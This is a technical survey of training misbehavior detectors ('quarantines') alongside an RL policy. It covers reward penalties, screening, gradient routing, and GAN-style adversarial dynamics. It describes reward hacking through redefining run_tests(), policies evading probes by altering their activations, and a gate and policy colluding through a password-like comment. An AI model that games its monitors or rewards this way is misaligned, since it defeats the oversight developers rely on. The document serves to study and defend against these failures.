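# Training a misbehavior quarantine jointly with the policy: misrouting, collusion and gaming

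## What a misbehavior quarantine is and what can train it

A misbehavior quarantine is the part of a training run that detects unwanted behavior and keeps it out of the finished model. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Scoring programs have loopholes, and a model that finds one can earn a high score by cheating. Training then reinforces the cheating. A quarantine runs a detector on the attempts. When the detector flags one, the training process can lower its score, discard it, or confine what the model learns from it to a set of parameters that the developers delete before release.

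The simplest quarantine uses a detector that the developers build before training and then leave fixed. Because the model changes during training, a detector that was accurate at the start may miss cheating that appears later. Training the detector together with the model might help, but the detector would need a training signal, and the most plentiful one in the run is the same score that the model can raise by cheating.

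### A coding model that can rewrite its tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems. The model is the policy, which means that it chooses the actions, here the successive pieces of a program. One complete attempt is a trajectory. The task reward is the score that training raises, and this environment gives 0.5 points if the program compiles and 3.0 more if it passes the unit tests. The tests run through a function called run_tests(), which the model's own answer can redefine, and a program that does this passes no matter how bad it is. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and without a countermeasure the model ended up doing it in every run.

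Training raises the reward through policy-gradient updates. The classic form is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. After each trajectory it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $G_t$ is the reward collected from that point on, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the policy took, weighted by how well they turned out. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the difference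 as the advantage. Wong and colleagues use a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy attempts each problem several times. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

In a hypothetical group of four attempts, one program solves the problem honestly and earns a reward of 3.5. Another redefines run_tests() and also earns 3.5. The other two compile but fail, and earn 0.5 each. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore pushes the policy equally toward tampering and toward solving the problem.

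### One verdict, three uses

If a detector, also called a monitor, flags the tampered program, the result depends on how the training process uses that verdict.

A reward penalty subtracts points from an attempt's reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking in code, has a flat penalty. Wong and colleagues also tried one that grows with the detector's score. With a penalty of 3.0, the tampered attempt's reward drops to 0.5, so it looks like a failure. Its advantage falls from +1 to about −0.58, and the update now pushes the policy away from it.

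Screening leaves the flagged attempt out of the update. If the trainer computes the mean and standard deviation over the remaining three attempts, the honest solution gets an advantage of about +1.41, the failures get −0.71 each, and the tampering attempt gets none. The policy therefore learns neither to tamper nor to avoid tampering from this attempt. Versions differ in whether a flagged attempt still counts toward the group's mean. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, screen out answers that pad their reasoning after the solution is already settled. They set both the reward and the advantage of a flagged attempt to zero, but they include the zero reward in the group's mean, which somewhat raises the other attempts' advantages.

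Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged but controls which neurons learn from it. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new neurons to a pretrained model, one to keep and one to sacrifice. They let the flagged attempt keep its 3.5 points and leave it out of the mean but not the standard deviation, so in the example its advantage is +1.33, the same as the honest solution's. The policy as a whole learns to tamper, but the flagged attempt updates only the sacrificial neurons, at double strength, and the developers switch those neurons off (ablate them) after training. The network that remains is called the deployment configuration.

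The three uses differ most in how they treat tampering that the detector misses. Any real detector systematically misses some kinds of misbehavior. Under a penalty of 3.0, missed tampering earns 3.0 points more than caught tampering, so training favors the missed kind. Screening also favors missed tampering, but less strongly, since only missed tampering gets reinforced. Under gradient routing, both kinds earn the same reward, so the reward gives the policy with all its neurons on no reason to prefer either. However, missed tampering updates both the neurons that will be kept and those that will be removed, so the method needs some reason why the learned tampering would not end up in the neurons that are kept.

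### Gradient routing step by step

The method and the proposed reason both come from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then uses these derivatives to adjust all the parameters. Gradient routing first multiplies the derivatives by a mask that depends on the example. A weight of 1 lets the learning signal through to a part of the network, and a weight of 0 blocks it. The mask acts only on the backward pass, where learning happens, so the whole network still produces the output on the forward pass.

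Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the full procedure on a small model that learned to write children's stories. They wanted the final model to lack knowledge of trees and forests, which came up in a fifth of the stories.

1. Expand. They added 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers.
2. Route. On words typical of the forest stories, the new neurons learned at the normal rate, while the original neurons in those layers learned at a reduced rate, in the extreme case a negative one. On all other text everything learned as usual.
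3. Ablate. They deleted the added neurons, then repaired the damage with a very short round of training on 64 ordinary stories.

The case for routing depends on what happens when many of the forest stories are unlabeled, because a developer with complete labels could simply discard the stories. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in which routing the labeled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider class of examples. Those features then contribute to the model's predictions on related unlabeled examples and reduce the errors on them. Because little error is left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features again.

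In the coding model, the caught cases would train the sacrificial neurons to redefine run_tests(). When the detector misses a tampered program, those neurons would already be producing most of the behavior, so the neurons that will be kept would have little left to learn. This requires the sacrificial neurons to be switched on while the model handles unflagged attempts. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer runs on any given input. A quarantine with a learned gate would also lose absorption if the gate turned off the sacrificial module for everything it classified as clean.

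Absorption is still a hypothesis. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with half the labels missing and found removal consistent with absorption. Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption in reinforcement learning weak.

Deleting neurons can also hurt the remaining network, since training never scored it on its own. Ward and colleagues therefore mix in "anchor updates", which train the policy with the sacrificial neurons off in a separate environment where it cannot cheat.

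### What can train the detector

Any of the three uses can work with a fixed detector or with one that learns, and its training signal can come from different sources.

Often nothing trains the quarantine. Ward and colleagues use fixed rules with deliberate blind spots. Wong and colleagues use either a large language model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, fit a probe once and then freeze it. A frozen detector can go out of date, but the policy's reward cannot change it.

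Labels from outside the loop can keep a detector current. These are labels that neither the task reward nor the detector's own output decides, such as judgments from a person reading the code or results from tests that the policy cannot edit. Updating the detector carries a risk even when the labels are perfect. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, worries more about a probe that trainers refit every hundred steps or so than about a frozen one, because a policy that keeps adapting to an updated probe may end up with activations that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, Nanda expects that a fresh detector, trained after the run so that it never influenced the policy, would probably work. The post presents both predictions as guesses.

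A detector can also train on an objective opposed to the policy's. In adversarial distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell their answers apart. The student's reward is the discriminator's score, and the discriminator later trains on the answers that fooled it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is a recent example.

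The task reward can also train the detector. Robotics already trains routers this way, though those routers have no safety role. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) describes a walking robot whose controller has several expert networks and a router that blends them, all trained together on a single reinforcement-learning objective. The designers added terms that reward the router for spreading its choices, to discourage it from settling on one expert too early. The task reward suits a router that picks a gait, because the router's only purpose is to help the robot walk well. It is less suitable for training a detector meant to catch cheating, because cheating corrupts that reward.

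One system can mix these sources, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment of Cloud and colleagues. Their policy moves around a small grid with two kinds of goal square, diamond and ghost. The designers want it to reach only diamonds, but the reward gives one point for either. Two expert networks share control of the policy, and a learned gate sets how much each contributes. In some episodes, a label shows which kind of square the policy reached. The training code then uses the label to route the update to the matching expert, a separate loss term trains the gate to favor that expert, and the code blocks the task reward from reaching the gate. In the other episodes nothing is blocked, so the task reward trains the gate. After training, the designers permanently set the gate to the diamond expert. When they removed the routing and did not guide the gate, the experts did not specialize reliably.

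### Misrouting, collusion and gaming

Misrouting is what happens when a gate sends material to the wrong place because doing so serves the gate's training objective. Sun (2026), in *Representation over Routing*, gives a clean mathematical case from a simulated moon lander. The policy has four estimates of the advantage of each action, from very short-sighted to very long-sighted, and a router blends them with weights $w_i$ that add up to one. The designers hope that it will pick the time horizon that suits the situation. But the blended estimate $\hat A_w = \sum_i w_i \hat A_i$ sits inside the objective that trains the router, and its slope with respect to the router's score $z_j$ for estimate $j$ is

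$$\frac{\partial \hat A_w}{\partial z_j} = w_j\,(\hat A_j - \hat A_w)$$

So the weight moves toward whichever estimate is larger than the current blend, and the formula has no term for how well the lander flies. Early in Sun's runs, the router selected the largest estimate more often than chance, and landing stayed poor. The matching failure in a quarantine would be a gate that files tampered programs as clean because that increases its reward.

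Collusion occurs when two trained components reach a joint solution that scores well but defeats the purpose of one of them, even if neither intends it. Suppose a coding policy and its gate both learn from the task reward, which comes from running the policy with its quarantined part switched off. Tampering then earns reward only if it reaches the neurons that stay on. Suppose also that, by chance, some tampered programs begin with a certain comment and the gate lets a few of them through. The reward reinforces both the policy's use of the comment and the gate's tendency to let programs with it through. After enough rounds, the comment works as a password, even though an outside reader would spot the tampering at once.

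Gaming requires only the policy to change, by shifting toward misbehavior that the detector misses. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a model answers questions such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earns 1.0, and the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earn an undeserved extra 0.1. The detector flags all of them except "indeed". Under a reward penalty, the policy converges on answers such as "A banana is indeed yellow." The detector stayed fixed during the run, so freezing a detector does not protect against gaming. It does rule out collusion, and misrouting in the sense used here, because both require a detector or gate that learns.

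The table sets the systems above against the uses and the training sources. A dash means that none of them combines the two.

| What trains the detector | Reward penalty | Screening | Gradient routing, then ablation | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | Wong and colleagues; Zhou and Tao | Wong and colleagues; Parekh and Goyal | Ward and colleagues | Gaming |
| Labels from outside the loop | The refitted probe that worries Nanda | – | Cloud and colleagues, labeled episodes | Gaming; activations that no probe can read |
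| An objective opposed to the policy's | Discriminator as reward in adversarial distillation | – | – | Gaming between updates of the detector |
| The task reward | – | – | Cloud and colleagues, unlabeled episodes | Misrouting; collusion |

### Influence with and without a gradient

A policy can adapt to a detector by two routes. Zhou and Tao happen to use both at once, with a single frozen probe whose score $q$ is high for activations $h$ that look like hacking:

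$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\, q(h), \qquad R^{\text{train}} = R^{\text{env}} - \alpha\, q(h)$$

On the left, the score is part of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and training differentiates through the probe to update the policy. The derivative from a single attempt gives the exact direction in which to shift the policy's activations to lower the score. The probe's own parameters stay fixed.

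On the right, the score only lowers the reward, and the calculation uses no derivative of the probe. Policy gradients don't need one, just as they don't need a derivative of the compiler or the unit tests, because the update runs the policy, observes the rewards and makes the actions that received higher rewards more likely. If some attempts happen to score lower on the probe than others, whatever those attempts have in common becomes more frequent. This selection occurs with any detector whose verdict affects the reward, including a human reader.

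Selection shapes a model less precisely than a gradient does, and Nanda lists the size of that difference among the unknowns. Selection can still change the model's internal representations. Wong and colleagues distinguish a policy that exploits the probe's existing mistakes from one that shifts its representations so that the probe misreads them. They saw both under an ordinary reward penalty, with no gradient through the probe. Their probe reads the activations of the policy being trained, so a change in the weights can change the probe's score even if the text stays the same. Parekh and Goyal prevent this by passing the policy's text through a separate, frozen copy of the original model and running the probe on that copy, so the policy can lower its score only by writing something different.

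The same distinction applies to a gate that learns from the task reward. If the gate blends two experts smoothly, as in the grid world, the reward signal reaches it as a gradient through the blend. If the gate makes a hard choice between keep and quarantine, a trainer can treat that choice as another action and reinforce it when the reward is high. The task reward then shapes the gate even though no gradient passes through the choice itself.

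## Theory: what a gate learns when the task reward trains it

A gate trained on the task reward learns which destination yields more reward. A small mathematical model shows why, and how much labeling the gate needs to learn anything else. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, but several published results in neighboring fields use the same algebra.

### Two destinations, two payoffs

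Take one kind of attempt, say a program that redefines run_tests(). A gate sends it to quarantine with probability $g$ and lets it pass with probability $1-g$. The gate computes $g$ from an adjustable score $z$ through the sigmoid function, $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The attempt earns $R_{\text{pass}}$ if it passes and $R_{\text{quar}}$ if it goes to quarantine, so the expected reward is

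$$J = (1-g)\,R_{\text{pass}} + g\,R_{\text{quar}}$$

The slope of the sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = g(1-g)\,(R_{\text{quar}} - R_{\text{pass}})$$

Training moves $z$ toward the destination with the higher reward. The formula depends only on the two rewards and the gate's current setting, not on whether the program cheated. Even if the gate's input made every hack obvious, training would teach the gate to use that information only to choose the destination with the higher reward. If quarantined attempts get zero reward, passing is the higher-reward choice for every attempt that could get any. The gate then drifts toward $g=0$ for both hacks and honest work, which is the same as having no gate.

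The same holds for a gate that makes a hard choice by flipping a weighted coin. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) analyzed such units, which output $y=1$ with probability $p$ and $y=0$ otherwise, and which all receive the same reward $r$. His REINFORCE rule moves a unit's score in proportion to $r(y-p)$, and he proved that the average move follows the slope of expected reward. Suppose $y=1$ means quarantine, a tampered program earns 1 if it passes and 0 in quarantine, and the gate quarantines it with probability 0.5. A pass moves the score by −0.5 and a quarantine leaves it unchanged, so the average move is −0.25, the same number the formula above gives.

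Some designers want this behavior. In learning to defer, a classifier either answers a case or hands it to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule hands the case over when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives a version that defers only when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by a set amount. These rules also compare only two payoffs. That is fine for deferral, as it was for the walking robot's router, because the training signal measures what the designers care about.

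The closest parallel comes from work on options. An option is a sub-policy, such as "walk to the door", with a termination gate that decides at each step whether to hand back control. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained that gate on the task reward. On arrival in a new state $s'$, an option $\omega$ with termination probability $\beta$ has the value

$$U = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',\omega) + \beta\,V(s')$$

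where $Q$ is the value of continuing and $V$ the value of choosing again. This is the formula for $J$ with other letters. Their setting has many steps, so $Q$ and $V$ count all later reward, and the slope at each state carries a weight for how often the agent arrives there. The gate still responds only to the difference between two values. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, proved that if the termination gate and the option selector read the same value estimates, the learned rule fires at every step. The agent then behaves as though nobody had trained the gate at all.

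### What labels add

Now suppose that someone labels the hacks correctly. A standard way to use the labels is to add a loss of $-\lambda\log g$ for each true hack, where $\lambda$ is the weight that the designers give to the labels. The loss is large when the gate lets a hack pass, and it contributes $\lambda(1-g)$ to the upward slope. Writing $\Delta = R_{\text{pass}} - R_{\text{quar}}$ for what a hack gains by passing, the total slope is

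$$\lambda(1-g) - g(1-g)\Delta = (1-g)(\lambda - g\Delta)$$

If $\Delta$ exceeds $\lambda$, the slope is positive below $g = \lambda/\Delta$ and negative above it, so the gate settles at that value. Otherwise the slope stays positive and $g$ goes to 1. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, the gate catches only a quarter of the hacks, even with perfect labels and after training has converged.

The halfway result depends on the logarithm. If the designers instead gave the gate a flat bonus $\eta$ for each hack it quarantined, the slope would be $g(1-g)(\eta-\Delta)$. The gate would then end up quarantining every hack if $\eta$ were greater than $\Delta$, and none if $\eta$ were less than $\Delta$.

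Options research has used additive terms of this kind to stop options from ending too soon. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) derives one from a deliberation cost, which is a penalty for switching options. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) lets the penalty vary with the state and the active option, and learns it from gaps between values. Neither term would turn a reward-trained gate into a detector, because a fixed penalty applies equally to honest and tampered programs, and a penalty learned from values is still derived from the reward.

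### Letting the policy respond

So far the gate has faced a fixed stream of attempts, but the policy is learning too. Let a hack that passes earn 1, a quarantined hack 0, and an honest answer 0.6. The reward and the labels both favor passing honest answers, so those keep their 0.6. Once the gate has settled, a hack is worth on average

$$R_{\text{pass}} - g\Delta = R_{\text{pass}} - \frac{\lambda}{\Delta}\,\Delta = R_{\text{pass}} - \lambda$$

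The label weight therefore works like a fine of $\lambda$ points per hack, as long as $\lambda$ is below $\Delta$.

| Label weight λ | Hacks caught | Average worth of a hack | Worth of an honest answer | What the reward favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | Hacking |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 | Hacking |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | Honesty |

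At $\lambda=0.5$ the policy earns more from honest work than from hacking, even though the gate misses half the hacks, because the other half fail often enough to lower hacking's average reward. The result therefore depends on how hard the task is. On a problem where honest work earns only 0.4, hacking earns more under the same gate, so the hacks that survive would tend to cluster on the hardest problems.

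The starting point also matters. Suppose $\lambda=0.25$, the gate starts at even odds and half the attempts are hacks. A hack is at first worth only 0.5, so the policy starts to move toward honesty. But each hack also lowers the gate's catch rate, and once that rate falls below 40%, a hack is worth more than an honest attempt. With equal step sizes, this happens when the share of hacks has fallen only from 50% to about 48%.

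By contrast, the reward only slowly weakens a gate that already catches 99% of hacks, because the gate's slope contains the factor $1-g$, which is now 0.01. The reward also pushes the policy to stop hacking, and at the same share of hacks, the push on the policy's score is about 40 times the push on the gate's. Hacks therefore nearly disappear before the gate changes much, and without hacks the reward does not change it further. In this model, a gate that starts out good can stay good, at least until the policy finds a kind of hack that the gate does not yet catch.

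### Missing labels

If only a random fraction $q$ of hacks are labeled, $\lambda$ applies only to that fraction while the reward applies to all hacks, so the effective weight is $q\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and half the labels missing, the gate catches 25% of hacks, and hacking again becomes the better strategy for the policy. Many pipelines would also treat unlabeled hacks as clean, which adds a second loss that trains the gate not to catch them. The catch rate then falls to about 19%.

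Designers can compensate for random gaps in the labels by raising $\lambda$. With a tenth of the hacks labeled, any weight above 4 would make honesty the better choice in this example. This fails when the gate can distinguish the hacks that will go unlabeled. It can then settle at $\lambda/\Delta$ for the labeled kind and at zero for the unlabeled kind, which the policy can use for full reward. No value of $\lambda$ changes this, because the label loss never applies to those hacks.

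The grid world of Cloud and colleagues allows for this. Both the policy and the gate receive a state that includes markers showing whether the training code will be given the type of each goal square. But their gate would gain little from using the markers, because the reward for using their quarantine is different.

### A quarantine that keeps earning

Because gradient routing leaves the quarantined module on and the reward unchanged, $R_{\text{quar}}$ is almost equal to $R_{\text{pass}}$, and $\Delta$ is close to zero.

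This helps with labeled hacks, because when $\Delta$ is tiny, even a tiny $\lambda$ exceeds it and the gate goes to 1. Cloud and colleagues gave their gate loss a weight of 0.01. That weight would catch 1% of hacks in the earlier example, where $\Delta$ was 1, although the comparison is rough because their loss terms are on different scales. The policy as a whole still hacks until the ablation.

The reward now gives the gate almost no gradient on unlabeled attempts. If the gate blends two modules, the remaining gradient depends on which module currently handles that kind of attempt better. The gate shifts toward that module, which then receives more of the learning signal and improves further, so chance differences early in training can determine which module handles which attempts.

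Mozannar and Sontag describe a benign version. Their expert is perfect on one group of cases, so the best simple classifier fits only the other group. This works because the expert is still available after training, whereas the quarantined module will be removed. Honest problem-solving and tampering could each end up in either module, which makes four arrangements with the same training reward. Only one leaves a model that solves problems and does not tamper. Ward and colleagues suggest that a mild form of this problem may explain why their method often does worse on the intended task than a reward penalty does. Unflagged attempts update both sets of new neurons, so some useful skill may go into the set that the developers delete.

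Equal reward also doesn't quite make the two destinations equal for the policy. When the kept and sacrificial sets of neurons are the same size, blocking the kept neurons from learning on flagged attempts halves the total update. The policy would then learn flagged hacks more slowly than missed ones. Ward and colleagues point out that this would make the monitor an indirect reward signal, so they double the update to the sacrificial neurons.

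### Why training cannot register the ablation

One might hope that training would sort the skills correctly because the final model will need them. But the training loss contains no information about the final model. Suppose the kept part of a network outputs a number $a$, the quarantined part outputs $b$, and training wants the sum to be 1:

$$L = (a+b-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(a+b-1)$$

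The settings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(5,-4)$ all have zero loss and zero slope, so training does not move away from any of them. Deleting $b$ leaves outputs of 1, 0 and 5, respectively. Ordinary training from $(0,0)$ raises both numbers equally until each reaches one half, so deleting $b$ then removes half the answer.

The argument carries over to real networks. Training computes the loss with the quarantined part switched on, and the derivatives describe small changes to that network. Deleting a module is a large change that is never tested during training. Adding labels for the gate does not fix this, because they train it where to send an attempt and give no information about how the kept part performs alone. The lack of testing also has a benefit. If nothing in training scores the ablated network, the reward cannot favor hacks that would survive the ablation, though a hack can still end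 up in the kept part by accident.

Something similar has happened in image generation. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image generator on outputs made with a router switched on, then leaves the router off in normal use. In some runs, the reward of the routed outputs kept rising while the gain with the router off peaked and then faded. The paper says the mechanism is not fully isolated. However, a loss that scores only the routed outputs would not reflect the fading.

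Deleting a module can also put the rest of the network in unfamiliar situations. Cloud and colleagues note that a remaining module may take over states that the deleted one used to handle, and that its training gives no reason to expect it to do well in them.

The remedy is to train the deployment configuration as well. In the toy example, adding a second loss $(a-1)^2$ leaves $(1,0)$ as the only solution. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Beyond Data Filtering*. When an example is confidently labeled harmless, they set the quarantined parameters to zero on the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. When it is confidently labeled harmful, they update only the quarantined parameters. They train on all other examples in the ordinary way. In their test of removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they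 used a quarter of the English text to train the network in its deployed form. The anchor updates of Ward and colleagues serve the same purpose in reinforcement learning.

The effect of this extra training depends on how it is scored. Suppose that a fraction $\mu$ of the attempts run with the quarantined part off, on the same hackable tasks and for the same task reward. A hack stored in the kept part earns 1 every time, while a hack stored in quarantine earns 1 only when the quarantine is on, or $1-\mu$ on average. So $\Delta=\mu$, and the reward again favors moving hacks into the kept part. At $\mu=0.2$ this incentive is a fifth as strong as when quarantined hacks earn nothing, but without labels the hacks still end up in the kept part. Training in the deployment configuration therefore needs tasks that the policy cannot hack, or labels good enough to take the reward away from hacks.

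### Where the model is too simple

The model gives each kind of attempt its own score $z$, but a neural gate shares parameters across kinds, so labels on one kind of hack can help it catch more of another. The effect of the task reward spreads in the same way, so a gate that learns to pass profitable unlabeled hacks may begin to pass labeled ones that resemble them.

It also measures $\lambda$ against raw reward, whereas GRPO divides reward by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts in a group earn 1 and half earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and $\Delta$ doubles to 2. A weight of 0.25 then catches 12.5% of hacks instead of 25%. If only one attempt in ten earns a different reward, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the same weight catches 7.5%. So the effective strength of the labels can change during a run even if $\lambda$ is fixed.

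Finally, the model assumes that training keeps sampling both destinations and both behaviors. Liu and Jing show that this can fail badly in the original option-critic settings, where the update multiplies each advantage by 250 before it reaches the action scores. Starting from four equally likely actions, a single advantage of 0.032 raises the sampled action's probability above 0.999, so other actions are almost never sampled in that state again. In about three fifths of states, they found that a typical option had locked onto an action that no optimal policy would take. A quarantine gate could lock in the same way, since its reward slope vanishes as $g$ approaches 0 or 1. The label slope $\lambda(1-g)$ stays large near $g = 0$, so labels can still correct a gate that passes everything, provided that the policy still produces hacks to label.

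### Blocking the reward at the gate

The obvious fix is to stop the reward from training the gate. If the gate is smooth, a stop-gradient does this by blocking the derivative that would flow back through the gate's output, without changing the output itself. If the gate samples its choices at random, the reward signal doesn't reach it through that derivative, so the trainer has to leave the gate's choices out of the reward update.

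Without the reward term, the slope for a labeled hack is $\lambda(1-g)$, which is positive whenever $\lambda$ is. The gate therefore goes to 1, and $\lambda$ determines only how fast. In the worked example, a hack then earns nothing, and honest behavior earns more even at $\lambda=0.01$. If labels are missing at random and the trainer ignores the unlabeled hacks, the gate only learns more slowly. If the trainer treats them as clean, the gate settles at $g=q$, so the share of hacks it catches equals the share that are labeled.

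Partial blocking does much less. Cloud and colleagues block the reward only in labeled episodes. Applied to a quarantine that forfeits reward, this rule would put the balance point at

$$g = \frac{q\lambda}{(1-q)\Delta}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $\Delta=1$ and half the hacks labeled, the catch rate rises from 25% to 50%. With 10% labeled, it rises only from 5% to 5.6%, because the reward still trains the gate on the unlabeled 90%.

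Even completely blocking the task reward's gradient into the gate does not solve the ablation problem or give the gate information about unlabeled kinds of hack. The policy can also still game the gate, because its own reward depends on the gate's decisions. Sun, whose reward-trained router soon collapsed onto a single estimate, lists stop-gradient routers as future work.

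## Theory: a detector and a policy trained against each other

A designer can give the detector an objective opposed to the policy's instead of training it on the task reward, so that whatever gets past the detector becomes its next training data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) work this way, and a large literature describes how their training fails. Most of these failures have a counterpart in a quarantine. However, a quarantine may have neither the automatically correct labels nor the truly opposed objectives of a GAN.

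### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. The generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from a real dataset. If real images follow the distribution $p$ and generated images the distribution $q$, the objective is

$$\min_q \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

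The discriminator raises this quantity by rating real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. The game is zero-sum, so any gain for one network is an equal loss for the other.

A particular image $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

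$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best rating is 0.75, and the generator gains by producing more images like it. Once $q$ equals $p$ everywhere, the best rating is one half for every image. Neither network can then improve by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $q$ converges to $p$ if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training adjusts $q$ directly. In practice, training takes only a few discriminator steps at a time and adjusts $q$ indirectly, through the weights of the network that produces it.

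### A discriminator that is too good

Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator rejects them confidently. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before the sigmoid, is $-D$, so the generator receives almost no signal when $D=0.001$. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator maximize $\log D$ instead, whose slope is $1-D$, or 0.999 at the same point.

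Arjovsky and Bottou showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that the problem can last well beyond the early steps. If real and generated images barely overlap, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat around almost every image. They proved that under the original objective, the generator's gradient shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. They also trained a GAN for 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Although the generated images looked very good, the new discriminator quickly learned to separate them from real ones.

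A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not need a gradient from its detector, but it does need differences in reward. If all four attempts at a hard programming problem redefine run_tests() and the detector catches them all, each attempt earns 0.5 after the 3.0-point penalty described earlier. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. A graded suspicion score would make the rewards differ again, but it would favor the tampering that looks least suspicious. If at least one of the four attempts solves the problem honestly, the policy can learn even with a perfect detector, because the honest attempt earns a higher reward than the others.

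### Why training can go in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers. In their "Dirac-GAN", the real data are a single point at 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives each input $x$ the score $\psi x$. In the linear version, the generator lowers the product $\psi\theta$ and the discriminator raises it. With step size $h$, updating both at once gives

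$$\theta' = \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi' = \psi + h\theta$$

The equilibrium is at $\theta=\psi=0$. Squaring and adding the two updates shows what happens to the distance from it:

$$\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = (1+h^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so every step moves the pair farther from the origin. With $h=0.1$ and a start at $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$, the discriminator's slope grows and pushes the generator toward the data. The generator reaches 0 after about 16 steps, but the slope is then near its steepest, so the generator overshoots. A full turn around the origin takes about 63 steps, and after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of about 1.64.

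Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the rotation. Mescheder and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium. When the two sides took turns updating instead of moving simultaneously, they cycled without settling. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) derives the same circling for zero-sum games with many parameters.

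A gradient penalty stops it by adding a loss on the discriminator's steepness, here $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which changes the discriminator's update to $\psi' = \psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi)$. Without the penalty, nothing flattens the discriminator when the generator reaches the data. With $\gamma=1$ and the same start, the distance after 100 steps is less than 1% of what it was. Mescheder and colleagues proved that such penalties also make larger GANs converge if training starts near an equilibrium and certain regularity conditions hold. On ImageNet, which has a thousand image categories, their GAN quickly collapsed without the penalty and trained stably with it.

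Separate learning rates are another common remedy. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved convergence to a local equilibrium when the generator's rate shrinks faster than the discriminator's, so that the discriminator can keep up. The proof assumes that the discriminator would settle if the generator stood still. The Dirac-GAN breaks this assumption, because for any fixed $\theta$ other than 0 the slope keeps growing. With fixed rates $a$ for the generator and $b$ for the discriminator, the algebra gives

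$$b\,\theta'^2 + a\,\psi'^2 = (1+ab)(b\,\theta^2 + a\,\psi^2)$$

The circle becomes an ellipse that still grows. Mescheder and colleagues also saw no convergence when they tried two time scales on this example. Heusel and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make their assumption hold. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on $\psi$ is the same as the gradient penalty.

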